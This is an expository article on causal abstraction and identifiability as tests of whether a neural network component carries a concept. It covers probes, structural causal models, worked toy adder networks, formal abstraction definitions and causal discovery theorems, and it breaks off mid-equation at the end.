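# Causal abstraction and identifiability as tests of whether a model component carries a concept

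## Causal models, interventions and the question asked of a trained network

Causal abstraction is a theory of the conditions under which a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. For example, a political scientist may explain an election by blocs of voters rather than individual voters, and a psychologist may explain an action by beliefs and desires rather than the firing of neurons. Identifiability, a separate notion, comes from statistics and causal inference. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions determine its value, rather than leaving several answers that fit equally well.

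Researchers have applied both ideas to artificial neural networks. A network turns an input into an output through layers of units, or neurons. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in earlier layers, and training adjusts the weights in these computations until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what any unit should stand for. Yet papers on the inner workings of networks regularly report that some component carries a concept. The component may be a neuron, a direction in the space of activations or a group of units, and the concept may be the grammatical number of a subject or the truth of a statement. What must someone show before making such a claim?

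### What a probe can establish

The simplest evidence comes from a probe, a small model that learns to predict the concept from the component's activations. The probe is usually linear, so its prediction depends on a weighted sum of the activations. If it predicts well on new examples, the concept is decodable from the component. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say the method was most popular in 2016–2019, when researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in the activations of language models and found much of this information.

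A probe can memorise which words go with which label, and then its accuracy reflects its training more than anything in the network. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains how *control tasks* guard against this. The researcher gives each word type a random label and trains the same probe on those labels. If the probe does as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. A probe can also pick up on something other than the intended concept. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work by Sahoo and colleagues in which highly accurate probes exploited the format of the task.

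A probe can pass every such check even if the concept plays no part in what the network does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network constructed to have this property. It adds three integers i, j and k, each between 0 and 9. Its three hidden units hold i+j, i+j+k and k, but the output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. On the input (3, 4, 5), the units hold 7, 12 and 5, and changing the 7 to any other value leaves the output at 12. Probes for i+j and k are still perfectly accurate. A researcher with only those two probes might well conclude, wrongly, that the network gets its output by adding i and j and then adding k.

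Trained networks can show the same split between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. These networks cut an image into patches and keep a vector of activations, called a token, for each patch. In the final layer, a probe on the object tokens recovered the count accurately, yet overwriting those tokens with activations from another run no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, overwriting the object tokens flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. So a failed probe doesn't rule out that a component affects the prediction. These results cover one kind of model on one task, and they don't show how often the split occurs elsewhere.

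Part of the trouble is the word "represents", which covers claims of quite different strength. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots from images and instructions, separates three of them:

- *Weak decodability*: a linear probe can extract a signal correlated with the feature, on inputs like those in its training data.
- *Strong decodability*: the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right value after someone alters the inputs on which the feature depends.
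- *Steerability*: shifting the activations until the probe reads a different value changes the model's decisions to match.

Only steerability is evidence about whether the network uses a component. The unit holding i+j in the adding network is strongly decodable, since the probe is correct on every possible input, but the unit is not steerable at all.

Linear probes are appealing largely because of the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations. In the simplest case, the subspace is a single direction, and the concept's value is how far the activations extend along it. If the hypothesis holds, a researcher can look for a concept with a weighted sum and change it by adding a vector. But the hypothesis only describes the shape of an encoding, so even the idle unit in the adding network satisfies it perfectly. Even when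 the hypothesis is true, a probe may miss part of the encoding. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a linear probe returns the single most predictive direction even when the concept fills a larger subspace. Probes trained on different data may then return different directions, each valid but partial.

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how far the field's claims go beyond the evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and compared what each claim asserted with what the method behind it could establish. Roughly half of the claims can be read as saying more than the method supports. This figure is rough because it depends on how they ranked verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use loosely. They attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to bad findings.

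### Structural causal models

Structural causal models describe what happens when somebody interferes with a system, and we need such a description to say exactly how a concept that is present differs from one that is in use. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines them using two kinds of variable. *Exogenous* variables are inputs whose values the model takes as given. Each *endogenous* variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables. A *context* is a setting of all the exogenous variables. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, each context gives exactly one solution to the equations.

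Here is a small model that will serve as the standard example of an algorithm. The outside inputs are a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and the equations are

S = a + b,  C = c,  y = S + C.

In the context (a, b, c) = (0, 0, 1) the solution is S = 0, C = 1, y = 1.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value instead of the one its equation would give. The intervention S ← 2 replaces the equation S = a + b with S = 2 and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the context (0, 0, 1), this gives y = 2 + 1 = 3. Without the intervention, S would be 0 in that context, since a and b are both 0. The intervention cuts S off from its usual causes but keeps its effects, so any resulting change in y is due to S.

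Observing a value differs from setting it. Suppose all eight contexts are equally likely. If we observe y = 3, we can infer that S = 2, because only the input (1, 1, 1) adds up to 3. But if we set y to 3, we learn nothing about S, which is still a + b. In causal inference, p(S | y = 3) is the distribution of S among the cases where y happens to be 3, and p(S | do(y = 3)) is its distribution after someone sets y to 3.

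Joshi and colleagues apply the distinction to refusal, in which a language model declines a harmful request. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still have no influence on refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and refusal. Replacing the activations and counting refusals again would show whether intervening there makes a difference, at least under the conditions tested. Even a large difference wouldn't show that the layer is the only mechanism of refusal, since another route through the network might also produce it.

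### The network as a causal model

A trained network fits the definition of a causal model directly. Its input is the context, its units and output are the endogenous variables, and each unit's equation is the arithmetic that computes it. Beckers and Halpern attach to every causal model a set of allowed interventions, often those that someone could carry out. That set is small for a voter or a neuron in a living brain, but for a trained network it includes setting any unit or group of units to any value.

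In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast networks with weather, brains and economies because researchers can measure and manipulate a network's units "with perfect precision and accuracy". There is no hidden common cause, because the whole system is on the machine. Researchers can also easily answer counterfactual questions about a single run. They can find out what the output would have been on the same input had one unit held another value by running the network again with that unit changed. But Joshi and colleagues stress that researchers cannot apply the answer to other inputs without a further model of how the network works.

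So in one sense there is nothing left to discover. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, researchers call this something of a paradox: anyone can walk through the operations that produced an output, and the walk tells them nothing about whether the model is robust to a certain kind of input or fair to different groups. The missing piece is a description in terms that people can use. In the vocabulary of abstraction, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) lays it out, the network is the *low-level model* and the algorithm that researchers suspect it of implementing is the *high-level model*. A concept is then a variable of the high-level model, like S. To claim that a component carries the concept is to claim that the component does in the network what the variable does in the algorithm. (Whether that is enough for representation in the philosopher's sense is a further dispute.)

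### Two small networks

Two networks small enough to work out by hand show why full access to a network doesn't make such claims easy to check. Like the algorithm, both take inputs a, b and c and output their sum. Geiger, Lu and colleagues use a similar three-number adder to introduce their method.

*Network 1* has hidden units h1 = a + b and h2 = c, and its output is y = h1 + h2.

*Network 2* has hidden units g1 = a + b + c and g2 = a + b − c, and outputs y = g1.

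On two inputs they give the following values.

| | Input (1, 1, 0) | Input (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | S = 2, C = 0, y = 2 | S = 0, C = 1, y = 1 |
| Network 1 | h1 = 2, h2 = 0, y = 2 | h1 = 0, h2 = 1, y = 1 |
| Network 2 | g1 = 2, g2 = 2, y = 2 | g1 = 1, g2 = −1, y = 1 |

Network 1 looks like a copy of the algorithm, with h1 in the place of S and h2 in the place of C. Network 2 looks different because it adds everything at once and computes a second quantity for no purpose. With the input (0, 0, 1), an intervention that sets S to 2 in the algorithm gives y = 3, and setting h1 to 2 in Network 1 also gives 3. Neither unit in Network 2 behaves like S, since setting g1 to 2 gives y = 2 and setting g2 to 2 leaves y at 1.

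But the hidden units of the two networks are related by

g1 = h1 + h2,  g2 = h1 − h2,

and these equations can be run backwards:

h1 = (g1 + g2)/2,  h2 = (g1 − g2)/2.

For the input (0, 0, 1) they turn (1, −1) back into (0, 1), and for (1, 1, 0) they turn (2, 2) back into (2, 0). No information is lost in either direction. Networks 1 and 2 are the same network in different coordinate systems. If the hidden state is pictured as a point in a plane, Network 1 gives its position along one pair of axes, and Network 2 gives the same point's position along axes at 45 degrees to those, on a different scale.

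Interventions also carry over to Network 2. On the input (0, 0, 1), we can set S to 2 by setting (g1 + g2)/2 to 2 and holding (g1 − g2)/2 at 1. This moves the units from (1, −1) to (3, 1), and the output becomes 3, as the algorithm requires. Testing the units one at a time would miss S because it is spread over both. The linear representation hypothesis allows any direction, so it does not distinguish between the two networks.

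Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call such a change of coordinates a *bijective translation*. They illustrate it with a network that rotates its two inputs, each 0 or 1, by 20 degrees. When both inputs are 1, the hidden units hold about 1.28 and 0.60, which don't obviously correspond to the inputs. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees recovers 1 and 1. Their definition covers any invertible map between the two sets of values, and rotations are only the simplest case.

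The unit g2 also shows how observation can mislead. A probe recovers a + b − c perfectly from g2, and g2 predicts the output y because both increase with a and b. Over the eight inputs, as g2 rises from −1 to 2 in steps of one, the average of y rises from 1 through 4/3 and 5/3 to 2. Yet no intervention on g2 alone changes y. Network 1 also has an idle direction, the direction of g2, since raising h1 by 1 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves y unchanged. Changing h1 or h2 by itself does change y, so interventions on single units miss this direction. Whether a network uses all its components therefore depends on what counts as a component.

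Causal abstraction defines when the algorithm is a correct high-level description of a network, given a choice of which components stand for S and C. In its *constructive* form, each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables. Identifiability concerns whether the evidence, including tests that swap activations between inputs, narrows the possibilities to one such description or leaves an *equivalence class*, a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

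## Definitions of causal abstraction

Every definition of causal abstraction compares two ways to get from a low-level intervention to a high-level state. The first is to run the low-level model under the intervention, then translate the resulting state into high-level terms. The second is to translate the intervention first, then run the high-level model under it. If the high-level model correctly describes the low-level one, both methods produce the same state.

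The definitions differ in how freely the translations may be chosen and in which interventions must pass the comparison. Beckers and Halpern set out five definitions, from loosest to strictest. They argue against the looser ones by giving pairs of models that satisfy them even though neither model sensibly describes the other.

### Exact and uniform transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the loosest of the five, *exact transformation*, in 2017. It applies to causal models that come with a probability distribution over contexts, and it uses two maps. The *state map* τ takes each low-level state, meaning a value for every endogenous variable, to a high-level state. The *intervention map* ω takes each allowed low-level intervention to an allowed high-level one. Every allowed high-level intervention must be the translation of some low-level one. Also, if one low-level intervention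 extends another by setting further variables, its translation must extend the other's translation. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if

P_H(v after ω(i)) = P_L(τ(w) = v after i)

for every allowed low-level intervention i and every high-level state v, where w is the low-level state. In words, intervening below and then translating gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and then running the model above.

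An election with 99 voters illustrates the definition. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, a variable for whether each of two advertisements runs, and a variable T for the total number of votes in favour. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The high-level model replaces the votes with three group totals, G1, G2 and G3, and replaces T with a variable for which side won. The state map adds up the votes in each group and checks whether T exceeds 49. If the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements, ω can leave them unchanged, and intervening in the low-level model and then applying the state map gives the same result as intervening in the high-level model. But Beckers and Halpern stress that this works only because interventions on single votes are not allowed, since forcing voter 3 to vote yes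 has no clear counterpart in a model that only has group totals.

Exact transformation can also hold between unrelated models, such as one of a thermostat and one of an election. Suppose the only allowed intervention in either model is the empty one, which changes nothing, and each model has a single context with probability 1. Each model is then certain to be in one particular state. If τ maps every thermostat state to the one state that the election model is certain to be in, applying τ to the thermostat model gives the same distribution over election states as the election model itself. A map in the other direction can be built the same way, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

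The trick uses a convenient choice of probabilities. A *uniform transformation* takes that choice away. With τ and ω held fixed, every distribution over low-level contexts must have some distribution over high-level contexts that makes the transformation exact. Beckers and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to a condition with no probabilities in it. There must be a *context map* κ, from low-level to high-level contexts, such that

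τ(L(u, i)) = H(κ(u), ω(i))

for every low-level context u and every allowed low-level intervention i. Here L(u, i) is the state of the low-level model in context u under intervention i, and H works the same way for the high-level model. All the later definitions use this equation.

Suppose a low-level lamp copies its switch, the high-level model has a lamp that is off in every context, and τ translates on as on and off as off. If the switch is certain to be off, this is an exact transformation, but it is not a uniform one because no high-level context matches a switch that is on. The definition of a uniform transformation, as Beckers and Halpern state it, does not exclude the unrelated thermostat and election models, although they say it does. The constant map from thermostat states to one election state satisfies the equation as long as κ sends every thermostat context to the election context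 that produces that state. The next definition excludes this pair by requiring τ to reach every high-level state.

One of two further counterexamples that led to that definition uses two models, each with binary variables X1 and X2. In model A, X1 copies an outside input and X2 copies X1. In model B, each variable copies its own outside input, so X1 has no effect on X2. The only interventions allowed are those on X1 in model A and those that set both variables to the same value in model B. The map τ leaves states unchanged, and ω pairs "set X1 to 1" with "set both to 1", and likewise for 0. Paired interventions give X1 and X2 the same values in both models, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though X1 causes X2 only in model A. But ω doesn't fit τ, because if τ maps X1 to X1, ω should pair setting X1 alone in one model with setting X1 alone in the other.

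The other counterexample adds a variable X\* to the high-level model that influences every other variable. The other variables behave as they do in the low-level model when X\* is 1, and can behave in any way when X\* is 0. The state map copies the low-level state and always adds X\* = 1. The larger model passes because no low-level state corresponds to X\* = 0. This "abstraction" is more detailed than the model it is supposed to simplify, and the extra detail is invented. For a network, this would be like crediting it with a concept that never varies in any of its states.

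### How the state map fixes the intervention map

A *τ-abstraction* repairs both faults. It derives ω from τ, so nobody gets to choose ω separately. To translate a low-level intervention X ← x, collect every low-level state in which X has the value x. The other variables may have any values, including ones that the equations would never produce. Then apply τ to all of these states. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which some variables Y have values y and all the others are free, the translation is Y ← y:

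ω(X ← x) = (Y ← y)  when  τ({w : X = x in w}) = {v : Y = y in v}.

At most one Y ← y can satisfy this. If none does, the low-level intervention has no translation.

In the voting example, setting 20 of the first group's 33 votes to yes and the other 13 to no fixes G1 at 20 and leaves everything else free, so the intervention translates as G1 ← 20. Forcing only voter 3 to vote yes allows G1 to be anything from 1 to 33. This intervention has no translation, because those values are neither a single value nor the full range from 0 to 33.

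The high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level model if three conditions hold:

- τ reaches every high-level state.
- Some context map κ reaches every high-level context and satisfies the equation for all allowed interventions.
- The allowed high-level interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones.

The models with X1 and X2 now fail because setting X1 alone translates to the same intervention in model B, which doesn't allow it. The model with X\* fails because τ doesn't map any state to one with X\* = 0.

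Because τ fixes ω, anyone who says that h1 stands for S must predict that setting h1 to 2 has the same effect in the network as setting S to 2 has in the algorithm. If researchers could choose ω freely, they could pair each intervention on a unit with any intervention on the algorithm that gave the same output, and agreement would mean little.

### Strong and constructive abstraction

Researchers can still choose which interventions to allow, and a narrow set makes the test easy to pass. *Strong abstraction* removes this choice too. Every possible high-level intervention must be the translation of some low-level one, and the equation must hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation.

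Beckers and Halpern give an example from physics that fails. The low-level model has an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, all set from outside. The high-level model has its kinetic energy K and potential energy P, and the state map is

τ(v, h, m) = (½mv², 9.81mh).

Setting the mass to a positive value leaves velocity and height free, so K and P can still take any values. The rule for translating interventions therefore maps this to the empty intervention, which does nothing at the high level. But changing the mass changes the energies. When v, h and m are all 1, K is 0.5 and P is 9.81. Setting m to 2 raises K to 1 and P to 19.62. Without an intervention, the high-level model gives only one result per context, so it can't match both pairs of numbers. However, the energy model is an ordinary τ-abstraction if we allow only the empty intervention and interventions that set all three low-level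 variables together.

Strong abstraction can also fail because some high-level intervention has no low-level counterpart. For example, the low-level model might be a 100 × 100 grid of black and white pixels, and the high-level variables might be the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. An intervention that fixes the upper count has to set every pixel in the upper half. This also restricts the left count, because a quarter of the grid belongs to both halves. Two concepts in a network could have the same problem if they occupy overlapping groups of units.

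*Constructive abstraction* is the strictest of the five. It is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable Yk has its own separate, non-empty group of low-level variables Zk, and the state map splits into one map per group:

τ(w) = (τ1(z1), …, τn(zn)),

where zk is the part of the low-level state w that belongs to group Zk. Some low-level variables may belong to no group, and the high-level model ignores them. The voters fit this definition once we extend the allowed interventions to whole groups of votes, because G1 depends only on the first 33 votes, G2 on the next 33 and G3 on the last 33. Beckers and Halpern suspect that constructive abstractions will come up most often in practice.

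The groups must be separate, and the variables within each group must also work in the same way. Suppose n variables X feed m variables Y through a table of weights, and we want to describe both sets by their averages. This works if and only if the outgoing weights of each X variable add up to the same number a. The average of Y is then an/m times the average of X, plus outside influences. If one X variable has outgoing weights that add up to 1 and another has weights that add up to 3, raising either by 1 changes the average of X by the same amount, but raising the second changes the average of Y three times as much. An average over units can therefore stand for a concept only if a given change in the average has the same effect on the rest of the network, whichever units produce it.

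### Checking Network 1

Network 1 computes h1 = a + b, h2 = c and y = h1 + h2, just as the algorithm computes S, C and y. Each unit takes the same values as the variable it stands for: 0 to 2 for h1, 0 or 1 for h2, and 0 to 3 for y. The state map sends h1 to S, h2 to C and the network's y to the algorithm's y, and κ leaves the inputs unchanged.

An intervention can leave h1 alone or set it to one of three values, which gives four options. There are three options for h2 and five for y, so there are 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 interventions, including the empty one. With eight inputs, that makes 480 comparisons. The algorithm and Network 1 match in all of them because their equations are identical apart from the names. Each high-level variable has its own unit, so the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of Network 1.

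Activations in a trained network can be almost any number, so the state map also has to assign a value of S to an activation such as 0.37, even if no input produces it. In this example, we could let S be any real number. But a concept like grammatical number can only be singular or plural, so it is much less clear which value to assign. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) avoids this question by defining a weaker notion, *interchange abstraction*, which compares the two models only under interventions that use values the low-level model produces on some input.

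If we drop C from the algorithm, the high-level model has only S = a + b and y = S + c, where c is still an outside input. Everything in this model is true of Network 1. The state map sends h1 to S and y to y, and ignores h2. Setting h2 to 1 leaves h1 and y free, so it translates as the empty intervention, just as setting the mass did. But on the input (0, 0, 0), setting h2 to 1 changes y from 0 to 1. Without an intervention, the high-level model gives only one value of y per context, so no choice of κ can match both values. Strong abstraction therefore fails, which means constructive abstraction fails too.

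Strong abstraction is a demanding standard for describing a large network. Suppose we insert a unit e = a between the input and h1, so that h1 = e + b. An algorithm that doesn't mention e now fails strong abstraction as well, because setting e changes h1 but corresponds to no intervention in the algorithm. A useful summary of a deep network leaves out most of the many layers between the inputs and any given component, so nearly every such summary will fail strong abstraction.

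These cases pass under other definitions. Lorenz and Tull use a version of constructive abstraction that compares an intervention on a set of high-level variables with an intervention on all the low-level variables in their groups, without intervening on variables outside those groups. Setting h1 to s gives y = s + c in both models, so the algorithm without C passes. They credit this definition to Beckers and Halpern, but their version differs from Beckers and Halpern's whenever an omitted variable matters. For the claim that h1 carries S, the looser version seems closer to what researchers usually mean, since h1 carries the sum of a and b whether or not the analysis includes h2. But passing it doesn't show what happens when an omitted unit changes, so anyone who reports a "causal abstraction" of a network should say which interventions the claim covers.

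### Approximate abstraction

Few scientific models exactly match the systems they describe. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of El Niño, a climate pattern in the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues had learned a high-level model of El Niño from detailed maps of wind speed and sea surface temperature. The model's predictions were close, but not identical, to the low-level outcomes when these were translated into the model's variables.

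To measure how close, we need a distance between high-level states. The choice is up to the user, and a researcher who doesn't care about some variable can give it a weight of zero. So a model may be a good approximation for one researcher and a bad one for another. Given a distance, the error of the high-level model is

min over κ, max over i and u, of distance(τ(L(u, i)), H(κ(u), ω(i))).

The error is the worst case over all allowed low-level interventions and contexts, using the context map that makes this worst case as small as possible. The error is zero exactly when the high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level model.

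If the contexts have probabilities, the error becomes an average over contexts, but it still takes the worst low-level intervention. The context map must also map the low-level distribution over contexts to the high-level one. Taking the worst low-level intervention can be too strict. For example, someone could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but heaters with fans don't do that. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an *intervention distribution*, which gives the probability that someone who makes a certain high-level intervention does it through each possible low-level one. The error then averages over contexts and these low-level interventions, and takes the worst case only over high-level interventions.

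The three versions can give very different numbers for the same pair of models. One example is Network 1 and the algorithm without C, with all eight inputs equally likely. The distance between two states is the difference in S plus the difference in y. For the third version, suppose anyone making a high-level intervention leaves h2 alone 98% of the time, sets it to 0 in 1% of cases and sets it to 1 in another 1%.

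| Version | Interventions | Contexts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probabilities | Worst low-level intervention | Worst | 1 |
| Probabilities over contexts | Worst low-level intervention | Average | 1/2 |
| Intervention distribution added | Worst high-level intervention, averaged over ways of making it | Average | 0.01 |

Setting h2 produces an error of 1 on the half of the inputs where it changes h2, so the average error is 1/2. If people set h2 only 2% of the time, the average falls to 0.01. An experiment that reports the share of successful interventions also averages over interventions, which is less strict than any of these, so a high score depends heavily on which interventions the researchers sampled.

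Beckers and colleagues compare their approach with the structural intervention distance, which Peters and Bühlmann proposed in 2015. This distance counts the pairs of variables for which setting one affects the other differently in the two models. It treats small and large differences equally and considers interventions on only one variable at a time. It also requires both models to have the same variables, so it can't be used to compare a network with an algorithm.

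Errors can also grow between levels. A high-level model within α of an exact abstraction is also within α of the low-level model. Suppose instead that we find an exact abstraction of a simplified copy of a network, and the copy is within α of the original. The abstraction's error as a description of the original can then be as large as kα, where k is the most that τ magnifies a difference between the copy and the original, so the abstraction may describe the original poorly.

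### Category theory and the conjecture about strong abstraction

Recent work restates these definitions in category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. A causal model assigns a set of values to each variable and a process to each equation. An abstraction is a family of maps from low-level values to high-level values. As before, running a low-level process and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then running the corresponding high-level process. Category theorists call such a family a *natural transformation*.

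*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) defines causal abstraction in this way and also describes a reversed version. The usual version lets us treat two states of a group of low-level variables as the same if they have the same effects, while the reversed version lets us do so if the group's causes affect them in the same way. For example, voters may differ in how much they favoured a proposition to begin with. Under the reversed version, we can still describe a group of them by its vote total if, once we know the total, knowing about the advertisements would not help us work out who voted which way.

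Lorenz and Tull found a mistake in the framework, which assumes that there is only one way to combine a model's processes into a process from X to Y. In a model where X causes Y, there are at least two. One feeds the given value of X into Y's equation. The other discards it, generates a new value of X and feeds that into Y's equation. The repaired definition covers only what Lorenz and Tull call *mechanism-level* abstractions, in which interventions must give the right results and each high-level equation must also correspond to its own piece of the low-level computation. In their version for probabilistic models, no low-level mechanism may help compute two high-level variables. An early unit that fed both the group for S and the group for C would violate this, although the algorithm could still be a constructive abstraction.

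Both papers also discuss Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. If the conjecture is true, the state map of every strong abstraction gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables.

Englberger and Dhami say they have counterexamples, including one in which two concepts lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the units. Network 2 has this form, since S is (g1 + g2)/2 and C is (g1 − g2)/2. These concepts don't have separate groups of units, but they don't form a strong abstraction in the original sense either. An ordinary intervention sets units to fixed values. Setting only g1 fixes S + C, setting only g2 fixes S − C, and setting both fixes both S and C. No ordinary intervention sets S and leaves C free, so the high-level intervention S ← 2 has no counterpart.

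Their other example puts three concepts along three directions in a plane. Researchers believe networks do something similar, called *superposition*, when they store more concepts than they have dimensions. Two numbers determine a point in the plane, so if we read off each concept as a weighted sum of those numbers, the values of two concepts determine the third. The state map therefore fails an even earlier requirement, that it reach every combination of the three, so the high-level model isn't a τ-abstraction at all.

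So neither example refutes the conjecture as Beckers and Halpern stated it. Lorenz and Tull point out that the idea behind the conjecture depends on allowing only ordinary interventions at the low level. With that restriction, they say, strong abstraction in their own framework is equivalent to having separate groups. They don't claim to have settled the conjecture, because their framework differs from the original in other ways. For networks, the more useful lesson may be that ordinary interventions are too limited to set a concept spread over several units.

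### Interventions on distributed variables

Geiger and colleagues generalise causal abstraction by allowing interventions that replace a unit's equation with another equation, where an ordinary intervention would replace it with a constant. Setting S to 2 in Network 2, with C left alone, is an intervention of this kind. Written out for the two units, it is

new g1 = 2 + (g1 − g2)/2,  new g2 = 2 − (g1 − g2)/2.

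On any input, (g1 − g2)/2 equals c, so the intervention replaces the two units' equations with g1 = 2 + c and g2 = 2 − c, neither of which is a constant.

Lorenz and Tull turn this into a definition with two steps. First, an invertible map ρ translates the network's units into new coordinates. Then the high-level model must be a constructive abstraction of the network in those coordinates. To set a concept, we apply ρ to the activations, set the coordinates that belong to the concept, and apply the inverse of ρ to get back to activations:

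new activations = ρ⁻¹(ρ(activations) with the concept's coordinates set to p).

For Network 2, ρ can be the change of coordinates that recovers the units of Network 1. So the algorithm is also an abstraction of Network 2 in this wider sense, and S and C can again change independently.

The same construction can exchange values between inputs. We run the network on a second input, read the concept's coordinates from that run and put them into the first run before translating back. Distributed alignment search, a method that learns ρ by gradient descent, uses such interventions. Lorenz and Tull credit the idea of distributed exchanges to Geiger and colleagues, but say that the earlier work neither derived the form of these exchanges nor defined the corresponding kind of abstraction.

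Once interventions can replace equations with other equations, we need a way to tell which of them act on variables of the same model. One sign is that the order of the interventions doesn't matter, and Geiger and colleagues give this property a significant role. In Network 2, setting S and then C gives the same activations as setting C and then S. The order does matter for S and the unit g1. Starting from (g1, g2) = (1, −1), setting S to 2 and then g1 to 0 gives (0, 1), while setting g1 to 0 and then S to 2 gives (2.5, 1.5). S and g1 each make sense as a variable, but they belong to different ways of dividing the network into variables.

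The new coordinates must also form a causal model with the same inputs and no loops. Mixing units within one layer creates no loops, because each layer depends only on earlier ones, but mixing a unit with another that it influences may create one. Apart from these requirements, the definition does not limit how complicated ρ may be. Researchers can therefore look for a concept in any invertible rearrangement of the activations that meets them. However, a sufficiently flexible ρ can make a network fit algorithms that have little to do with how it works.

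## Theorems on when data determine causal structure

Causal abstraction compares two causal models that someone has already written down. In most sciences nobody has the detailed model, so researchers must work out from data which variables cause which. Identifiability theorems give the conditions under which this is possible.

Many of these theorems concern the *causal graph*, which has a node for each variable and an arrow into each variable from every other variable in its equation. A variable's *parents* are the variables with arrows into it. The models in this literature also give each variable its own random *noise* term, which is independent of the other noise terms and represents influences outside the model.

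Suppose an unknown model with graph G produced a distribution over the variables. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, call G identifiable if no model in the assumed class with a different graph produces the same distribution. This definition assumes that we know the distribution exactly, so collecting more data of the same kind can't help when a graph is not identifiable.

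If the class includes every causal model, no graph is identifiable. We can put the variables in any order, let each depend on all earlier ones, and find equations that reproduce the distribution. Every positive result therefore needs an assumption about the equations or another kind of data.

### Two directions that fit equally well

Let X be Gaussian with variance 1, and let Y = X + N, where N is Gaussian noise with variance 1. All means are zero. Y then has variance 2, and the covariance of X and Y is 1.

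Now suppose that Y causes X instead. Let Y be Gaussian with variance 2, and let X = 0.5Y + M, where M is Gaussian noise with variance 0.5. Then X has variance 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The variances and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so the two models produce the same distribution and the causal direction is not identifiable from it.

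The models still give different results under interventions. If we set Y to 4, the mean of X stays at 0 in the first model but becomes 2 in the second.

### Markov equivalence

With three or more variables, independences in the data can reveal some of the arrows. The chain X → Z → Y, the reversed chain and the fork X ← Z → Y all imply that X and Y are independent once we know Z. The graph X → Z ← Y instead implies that X and Y are independent until we learn Z. In the adding algorithm, for example, a and b are independent, but if we know that S = 1 and a = 0, we can infer that b = 1.

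Graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*. Verma and Pearl proved in 1991 that two graphs are in the same class exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same *immoralities*, which are places where two unconnected variables both point to a third. X → Y and Y → X connect the same pair and have no immoralities, so independence tests can't distinguish them.

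Even finding the right class takes an assumption. The standard one is *faithfulness*, which means that the distribution has no independences beyond those the graph implies. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, give a case where it fails:

X1 = N1,  X2 = −X1 + N2,  X3 = X1 + X2 + N3.

Peters and Bühlmann simulated 100 data sets from a model in which X1 affects X3 directly and through X2, and the two effects cancel, so X1 and X3 are independent. Two standard search methods returned X1 → X2 ← X3 for every data set, which omits the direct arrow from X1 to X3. Peters and Bühlmann note that nobody can fully test faithfulness from data.

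### Non-Gaussian noise and non-linear functions

The tie between X → Y and Y → X depends on the fact that uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. Suppose instead that X and N are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and again Y = X + N. The variances and covariance are the same as before. The best reverse model is still X = 0.5Y + M, but now M is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0. The reverse model fails because M depends on Y, even though the two are uncorrelated, and the noise in these models must be independent of the parents.

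In a two-variable linear model Y = φX + N, with φ ≠ 0 and N independent of X, a linear model in the reverse direction, from Y to X, exists only when X and N are both Gaussian. Shimizu and colleagues extended this result to larger graphs in 2006, showing that the whole graph is identifiable if every equation is linear with non-zero coefficients and all the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian.

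An *additive noise model* allows curved functions too. Each variable is Xj = fj(parents of Xj) + Nj, with the noise added at the end. For two variables, Peters and colleagues give a differential equation that must hold if a reverse model is to exist. Write ξ for the logarithm of the density of X and ν for the logarithm of the density of the noise. When f is linear with slope a, the equation reduces to

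ξ''' = −a ξ'' ν''' / ν''.

If the noise is Gaussian, ν is quadratic, so ν''' is zero. Then ξ''' is also zero, so ξ is quadratic and X is Gaussian, as in the example that produced the tie.

For a general f, the equation is longer but still of third order in ξ, so three numbers determine a solution. Under a mild condition, the distributions of X that allow a reverse model for a given function and noise distribution therefore form a space of at most three dimensions, while the space of all continuous distributions has infinitely many. Zhang and Hyvärinen sorted the exceptions into five classes in 2009. One is the linear Gaussian case, and the others need densities with unusual shapes and matching parameters. In all five, f is linear or strictly increasing or decreasing, so a U-shaped function always determines the causal direction.

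The theorem for many variables has a further catch. Let X1 be uniform, and let

X2 = f2(X1) + N2,  X3 = f3(X1) + aX2 + N3,

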